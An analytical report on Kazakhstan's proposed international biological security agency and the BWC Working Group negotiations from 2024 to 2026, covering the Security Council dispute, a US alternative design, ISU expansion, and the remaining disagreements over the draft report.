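The states' statements are better evidence for Zanders than the resolution is. China and Singapore supported an organisation, the United States was planning one, and the EU spoke of a need for institutionalisation. It is fair to conclude that several important governments wanted a permanent body of some kind and that no country was prepared to force a vote against discussing one. Kazakhstan's delegation told the OPCW's annual conference that the resolution "calls to consider the establishment of" the agency, which is a little stronger than the text allows.

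### From safety to security

The agency also got its new name during the talks in New York. Kazakhstan writes that states negotiating the resolution clearly preferred "security" to "safety". In English, biosafety is mainly about preventing accidents and biosecurity about preventing theft and misuse, so an agency for biological safety sounded like a competitor of the WHO. The new name was closer to the purpose of a weapons treaty.

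Kazakh and Russian each have only one word for "safety" and "security", as The Trench points out, so the agency could change its English name and keep its Russian one. Translation may have caused some of the confusion about the agency's purpose, but it does not explain the vaccine projects in the concept note.

In Geneva that December, many delegations praised the new name and Kazakhstan's willingness to revise the proposal. The new name does not remove the overlap with the WHO, however. Kazakhstan still thinks the agency could work on both safety and security, and it notes that the WHO works on security as well. The WHO publishes guidance on laboratory biosecurity and can send a team to inspect laboratories.

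### The dispute over the Security Council

When the Working Group returned to institutional questions on 6 December 2024, Russia suggested that it could support the agency if the agency reported to the UN Security Council. Others replied that any organisation for the Convention should stand alone and answer to the states parties, according to CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024).

The disagreement matters because, if the agency needed the Council's approval to investigate a laboratory, any of the five permanent members could veto an investigation of its own laboratories or those of an ally. India complained at the same session that some countries already "can simply shield themselves from investigations under Article VI" (*Statements/Interventions during the Fifth Session of BWC WG*, 2024). It wanted verification to cover everyone equally, even if this meant revising the Convention.

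Kazakhstan had sought a compromise in the papers it circulated eight days before the debate. Under *Possible elements of a Draft Statute* (2024), the agency would answer to its members and report to the Security Council only "when appropriate", for example when a report mentions international peace and security.

This gives Russia a formal link between the agency and the Council, and gives the others an agency that its members control. The Council would receive information but have no say over the budget, the choice of Director-General or the secretariat's work. It could still discuss the information and take its own decisions, subject to the usual veto.

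The phrase "when appropriate" is the weak point because Kazakhstan does not say who would decide whether a report should go to the Council. If the secretariat decided, countries could pressure it to keep a case out of the Council or to bring one before it. The members could settle this with a rule, but they would have to agree on one.

It is unclear whether the compromise is enough for Russia. Kazakhstan has nearly met Russia's condition if Russia only wants the Council to receive reports. But if Russia wants the Council to direct the agency, no wording is likely to satisfy both Russia and the countries that answered it. Russia stated its condition after Kazakhstan had circulated the new rule, which suggests that Russia wanted more than the rule offered. China also has a veto, but Shen did not ask for a Council role when he backed an organisation in October.

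Russia may once have viewed such arrangements differently. In a note on his copy of Kazakhstan's concept paper, Zanders writes that both Russia and the United States wanted the OPCW to be independent of the Security Council.

### An American alternative

In 2024, the United States proposed an alternative to Kazakhstan's design in *Possible Structure/Functions of a BWC Implementation Organization*. The paper had ten co-sponsors: Australia, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Hungary, North Macedonia, Slovenia, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The United States called it "one possible model". Introducing it in Geneva, the American delegation compared the Working Group's seven topics to car parts that still had to be assembled.

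The American organisation would have the same three organs as Kazakhstan's agency and, like it, would take in the two mechanisms once they existed. Both the conference and the council could vote if members could not reach consensus, a situation Kazakhstan had not addressed. The United States proposed no role for the Security Council in running the organisation.

In 2023, the United States explained why it did not want to copy the OPCW's routine inspections. *U.S. Approach to the Working Group* (2023) argued that tens of thousands of sites around the world have dangerous pathogens or equipment that could serve a weapons programme, and that inspectors could visit very few of them each year. During those visits, they would struggle to tell peaceful work from military work. A country that wanted to cheat could also leave its weapons laboratory off the list of sites, since it would need only a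 small, ordinary-looking space.

The 2024 paper therefore proposes "familiarization visits". Staff from the secretariat would tour two kinds of places:

- laboratories with the highest level of containment, or the next best in countries that have none, if the government owns, runs or mostly funds them
- the headquarters of national biodefence programmes that governments have declared

The secretariat would arrange visits well in advance and spread them fairly across the regions. Visitors would receive briefings and meet national authorities, but they would have no right to see security secrets or confidential business information. In the debate, the United States presented the visits as a way to build transparency and encourage cooperation, and as a possible substitute for routine verification visits.

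Visits like these could show whether a country regulates its most dangerous laboratories properly. They would be poor at finding a hidden weapons programme, for the reasons the United States gives against inspections. They would also miss private companies almost entirely, and visitors to a biodefence programme would see the headquarters but not necessarily the laboratories. These limits make the visits easier for governments and industry to accept, but of little use to a country that wants real verification.

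The organisation proposed by the United States would have a stronger role than Kazakhstan's agency in investigating alleged biological attacks. The United States wanted it to have "an effective capability" for these investigations and suggested keeping a core team of experts in the secretariat. Between investigations, the team could take part in the visits and help with scientific reviews. Until states parties agreed on a verification annex, Kazakhstan's agency would only support investigations by the UN Secretary-General. Both countries left the procedures for dealing with suspicious laboratories to later talks.

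The organisation would cost less than the OPCW, which, according to the paper, has about 450 permanent staff and an annual budget of about 83 million euros. The paper's 11 December version says only that the cost would be "substantially lower", but CBW Events reported that the Americans had spoken of about half in the debate five days earlier. Half would be around 41 million euros a year, roughly forty times what the ISU cost in 2022. The treaty's members often fail to pay for the ISU on time, so even an organisation of this size would be a big commitment for them.

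One delegation suggested that the visits should be voluntary, but the United States replied that they would not be. Other countries welcomed the idea as a useful point for discussion, but asked what the visits were for and wanted more detail before considering them. Delegations commented more on the car analogy. Sweden, a co-sponsor, asked whether the Convention needed a Fiat Uno or a school bus and preferred the Fiat, as did Italy. Kazakhstan asked how delegations could make sure that the wheels fitted the car.

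Seven of the ten co-sponsors belong to the European Union, which had said a month earlier that it was too soon to endorse a specific solution. They could argue that co-sponsoring the American paper was consistent with that position because it was only a model for discussion. Even so, their support suggests that they were willing to work on a detailed design within the Working Group if it was closer to their own views.

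India backed neither plan. In its statement, the Indian delegation took note of the American proposal but did not mention Kazakhstan's. India favoured a stronger institution, "by whatever name it is called", that would be as lean as possible and funded mainly by regular contributions from members. It wanted the institution to deal with cooperation, science and compliance without unnecessarily burdening private companies. It also wanted to discuss the political and technical sides of the secretariat's work separately.

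CBW Events noted that, by the end of the debate, delegations seemed to accept that the ISU would have to grow if states parties adopted the two mechanisms, and that a full organisation would follow if negotiations to strengthen the Convention succeeded. That order put Kazakhstan's agency last. The session closed a week later without agreement on even the two mechanisms.

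## The proposal and the Working Group's draft report, 2025 to 2026

The two mechanisms came close to being adopted, well ahead of any agency. On 8 December 2024 the Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, circulated a draft decision that would have allowed a special conference to set up both in 2025. The plan had a lot of support, but Russia stopped it on the second-to-last evening of the session.

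Russia objected on procedural grounds. Its delegation interpreted the group's mandate differently from supporters of the conference, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Under the mandate, the group adopts a report "at the completion of its work", and a special conference may then consider that report. Russia presumably argued that the group could not send two items to a special conference before finishing the rest. By past practice, a special conference also needs consensus to produce a result, so there was little point in calling one against Russia's will. The group ended the session without trying to adopt its usual factual report.

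Thirty-nine countries set out the opposite reading of the mandate in a working paper. They included the United States, Japan, South Korea and almost all European Union members, but not Kazakhstan. Guthrie thought Russia was using procedural objections to prevent discussion of substance, whereas Iran's objections over the years had been substantive. He added that outsiders had no clear indication of what either government wanted from the Convention.

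After this failure, the mechanisms went back into a single package with the group's seven topics, under the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. The package also included the question of a future organisation, so a dispute over sanctions or scientific advice could now delay a decision on it too.

### The draft of October 2025

Meyer sent delegations an outline in May 2025 and a fuller "rolling text" in July, which they debated in August. The *Draft final report of the Working Group*, dated 1 October 2025, turned this material into recommendations for a BWC Review Conference or special conference.

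On institutions, Meyer proposed that states parties "continue to explore and develop options" for a "dedicated organization or other international agency". He did not name the IABS there, set a deadline or assign the task to anyone in particular.

The part on verification included the same options. Meyer proposed a new working group, open to all states parties, that would meet for about 20 days a year to develop compliance and verification measures. One of its seven subjects would be the institutions that verification requires, including a possible organisation or agency. The group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, or to an earlier special conference. States would therefore study an agency and verification together, instead of founding the agency first as Kazakhstan wants, and might not decide for years.

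Meyer was much more specific about the ISU. It would continue to operate unless states parties decided otherwise as part of a decision on stronger institutions. It would no longer need a new mandate at every Review Conference, though the conferences would still examine its work. The fourth post, which expires in 2027, would become permanent, and three new ones would bring the staff to seven.

He also proposed a five-year budget with a 5 per cent contingency, and a target of one full year's costs for the Convention's cash reserve. Contributions to the reserve would remain voluntary. States three or more years behind on their dues could be offered a payment plan, which is milder than the loss of voting rights in Kazakhstan's draft statute.

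Much of the work that Kazakhstan had planned for the agency would go to the ISU or to new bodies that it supports:

| Task | Kazakhstan's draft statute (2024) | Meyer's draft report (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| CBM reports | The agency takes over the system | The ISU keeps it and trains states to file reports |
| Cooperation and assistance | The agency hosts the mechanism | A mechanism under the Review Conference, with support from the ISU |
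| Scientific advice | The agency hosts an advisory body | A separate mechanism, with support from the ISU |
| Help after an attack | Members can request it through the agency before the Security Council decides | The ISU keeps a database of offers; voluntary guidelines cover requests to the Security Council |
| Verification | The agency prepares for rules that states parties write later | A new working group develops measures |

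This arrangement would be far cheaper than an organisation. The ISU estimated that 20 days of verification talks would cost about 600,000 US dollars a year, roughly 30 per cent of the Convention's annual budget, which puts that budget at around 2 million dollars. CBW Events reported that the first phase of measures would cost two to three times the current budget, so perhaps 4 to 6 million dollars a year. The organisation the United States described in 2024 would have cost around 41 million euros. Even so, many delegates were struggling to get their governments to agree to the smaller increase.

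### Kazakhstan gets the agency's name into the text

On 14 October, two weeks after the date of Meyer's draft, experts met in Almaty for a seminar on the Convention's fiftieth anniversary and "The IABS Initiative". They discussed the challenges and opportunities for the agency, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances Global Biosafety Agenda at BTWC Anniversary Seminar in Almaty* (2025). Kazakhstan has also promoted its design on the sidelines of the Working Group. El.kz reported that the country's ambassador in Geneva, Yerlan Alimbayev, briefed diplomats there on updated draft documents.

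That October, Zanders argued in The Trench that such a detailed statute might get the proposal excluded from the talks. He advised Kazakhstan to make the project a testbed for technical studies instead. The October draft provided for such work, because Meyer wanted to encourage states to try out verification measures with industry and send their findings to the new working group. A country could run these trials without waiting for agreement on voting rules or seats on an executive council.

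In the negotiations that December, Kazakhstan asked for much less than its statute proposed. Meyer had cut the draft to 29 pages and was taking delegations through it paragraph by paragraph. To save time, he had adopted Canada's suggestion that any amendment with only one supporter be dropped. He told delegations, "Consensus here is not a veto – this is not the Security Council."

On 9 December Kazakhstan added the words "international agency for biological security" to the paragraph on institutions for verification. Germany, which had co-sponsored the American alternative a year earlier, tried to amend the new wording. No other delegation spoke in support of the amendment, so Meyer marked the paragraph as agreed.

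The next day Kazakhstan proposed a similar phrase for the section on institutional arrangements, and Meyer suggested copying the wording that delegations had just accepted. CBW Events reported that Germany proposed its amendment again, this time with support from several countries, including Kazakhstan. Meyer refused because accepting the amendment would have set a precedent for reopening agreed paragraphs.

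Kazakhstan would hardly have supported an amendment that deleted its agency, so the disagreement with Germany was probably about how to present the agency among the other options. The episode was an advance for Kazakhstan, since Meyer's October text had mentioned no specific design. But delegations had accepted the paragraph only provisionally, and they can withdraw their agreement if the report fails. The paragraph would also only give a future working group the job of considering the agency, without committing anyone to create it.

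Delegations discussed institutions again on 11 December. One request was for the report to state that a larger ISU would not prejudice the development of a dedicated organisation. Russia objected to naming the UN disarmament office as the permanent home of the fund for cooperation projects, arguing that the arrangement would have to change once the Convention had its own organisation. Others replied that such an organisation was at least a decade away, even if negotiations began at once.

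The session closed on 12 December with about half the text agreed. The annual meeting of states parties opened the following Monday and closed the same day. For the third year in a row, Russia had objected to the arrangements for observers, so the meeting could not discuss anything of substance.

### A larger secretariat of unknown size

On the third day of its extra session in February 2026, the Working Group returned to the ISU. Delegations accepted the paragraph on expanding the unit but left the staff numbers open, since these depend on how much work the rest of the report creates. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, the United States also changed Meyer's text to state what size the ISU "should" be rather than what size it would be, because only a Review Conference can decide this. Another delegation wanted to keep the paragraph open until it knew how many staff each mechanism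 would get. Meyer answered that the numbers had been left blank for this reason.

The group had therefore agreed to enlarge the secretariat, but not on seven posts or any other number. By the end of the week it had agreed, formally or informally, on 75 per cent of the text, up from about 60 per cent on Monday, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

A harder argument that week was over who would run the mechanisms between Review Conferences. Some delegations wanted the annual meeting of states parties to oversee them and make decisions, while others wanted to reserve all such powers for the Review Conference. Under the second approach, if a Review Conference failed to agree on the members of the scientific committee, for example, the mechanism could stall for five years. There is a precedent for avoiding such a delay. In 2016 the Review Conference could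 not agree on a work programme and passed the task to the next annual meeting, which adopted one.

Kazakhstan's agency would have had an annual conference and a council for such decisions. The Convention has neither, so states that set up the agency's parts separately have to find a substitute for both. Russia's conduct in 2023, 2024 and 2025 also showed how easily one country can keep the Convention's annual meeting from doing substantive work.

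Kazakhstan also took part in the wider negotiation. In February Meyer picked one of its diplomats, Talgat Ashetov, to join colleagues from Japan and Pakistan in brokering an agreement on rules of procedure. Kazakhstan, four other countries and the European Union helped pay for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August session. But none of the 12 side events that UNODA lists for that session was about the agency.

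### American policy since 2024

The United States showed new interest in verification in September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that it would be "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to control biological weapons. Such a system might ease the problems with inspections that the United States had raised in 2023 if it could find suspicious patterns in large amounts of data, but Trump did not say how it would be designed.

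Guthrie wrote in CBW Events that a shared system trained on classified information might leak it, and that countries might not trust a system that cannot show how it reached its conclusions. A finding that a laboratory is probably making weapons would be a serious accusation, and the accused country would want to see the reasoning.

The United States held a side event on the plan in Geneva that December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, attended, a sign of political interest, though many aspects of the plan were still unresolved. By August 2026 the emphasis had shifted, and the United States and Germany hosted a panel on using AI to modernise the implementation of the Convention. The programme on UNODA's page separated practical near-term uses from longer-term opportunities that would require more mature models and more of the necessary data.

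It is not clear how the AI plan relates to the organisation that the United States proposed in 2024. Somebody would have to collect the data, run the system and decide who could see the results, and a permanent organisation would be an obvious candidate. But Guthrie does not mention the 2024 proposal again in his reports on the 2025 and 2026 sessions. The United States does not seem to have withdrawn the proposal, but has not made it a priority in the negotiations.

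American positions on other parts of the package have hardened. In 2022 the United States advocated endorsing the Tianjin guidelines, a Chinese-backed code of conduct for scientists. In December 2025 it refused to accept a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning any others, and in August 2026 it wanted to delete the reference. In February 2026 it also tried to limit the proposed verification talks to Articles I and II of the Convention, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the exchange of technology under Article X.

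### Ninety-three per cent agreed

At the start of the ninth session, in August 2026, Meyer wanted the plenary to confirm text that delegations had already accepted in informal talks, but there was an objection to the first paragraph. He asked several delegations why they could agree to something in the informal talks but not in the plenary. The session made more progress once he split the remaining disputes among small groups, although delegations with only one person in Geneva could not follow all the groups.

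On the last day, 21 August, Meyer announced that 93.5 per cent of the text had formal or informal agreement. Nearly all of that was formal, since he had put the formal share alone at 93.1 per cent a little earlier, according to the United Nations transcript. The figure measures the amount of text and not the difficulty of what is left. Meyer himself compared the talks to climbing in the Himalayas, where the last steps are the problem. These were the main disputes:

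- **Consensus.** Some countries wanted every decision in the new bodies to need the agreement of all, while others feared giving each country a veto.
- **The annual meeting.** Delegations still disagreed about whether it could take decisions on the mechanisms.
- **Sanctions and export controls.** Importing countries wanted to be able to challenge refusals to sell them equipment and materials, and exporting countries wanted to keep control of these decisions. The two sides agreed on one paragraph in August but not on everything under it.
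- **Verification.** Most of the text was agreed, but delegations had argued during the week over whether future measures could be legally binding.
- **Money for cooperation.** The United States objected to contributions from donors that are not states parties, such as the European Union. Every other delegation that spoke was in favour of a wider pool.
- **The choice of scientific experts.** The United States alone had blocked a compromise on geographical and gender balance.

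CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected to the direction of the report in recent sessions. Their ministers had met a week before the August session and promised to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. Iran has long demanded that the Working Group treat all parts of its mandate equally. Guthrie thought this hard to apply literally, since nobody had suggested that confidence-building, for example, needed its own working group as verification did.

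Russia focused mostly on the principle of consensus. On the final afternoon it asked to put a paragraph about the scientific mechanism in square brackets, which mark disputed text, because it considered the paragraph inseparable from consensus. It also wanted states to consider its earlier proposal that they declare military laboratories abroad.

Some of the remaining differences were over single words. One sentence in the draft said that the body that would advise on assistance "should" produce a report on cooperation under Article X. The United States wanted "may", and Iran wanted "will". The choice would determine whether countries that complain about export controls get a regular report on the subject or only the possibility of one.

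On his last working day in Geneva, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 Review Conference, was optimistic about an agreement and called the mechanisms a first step towards a more solid institutional framework. But he warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and would fall back to where it stood in 2021, before states had agreed to discuss verification again. He did not expect states to repeat the effort.

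Guthrie also doubted that many countries would pay for another four years of talks after a failure. Individual delegates were already wondering whether to work instead through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol could accommodate investigations and scientific advice, but it has no equivalent of Article X, so an agency under it would have no treaty basis for the cooperation and assistance that Kazakhstan has made central to the IABS.

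The tenth and last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program*, so there was no result as of 5 December. The annual meeting of states parties is on 14 to 16 December and is due to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference. Even if the Working Group adopts its report, the Review Conference would have to approve the recommendations and could reopen the text, including the paragraph that mentions Kazakhstan's proposed agency.
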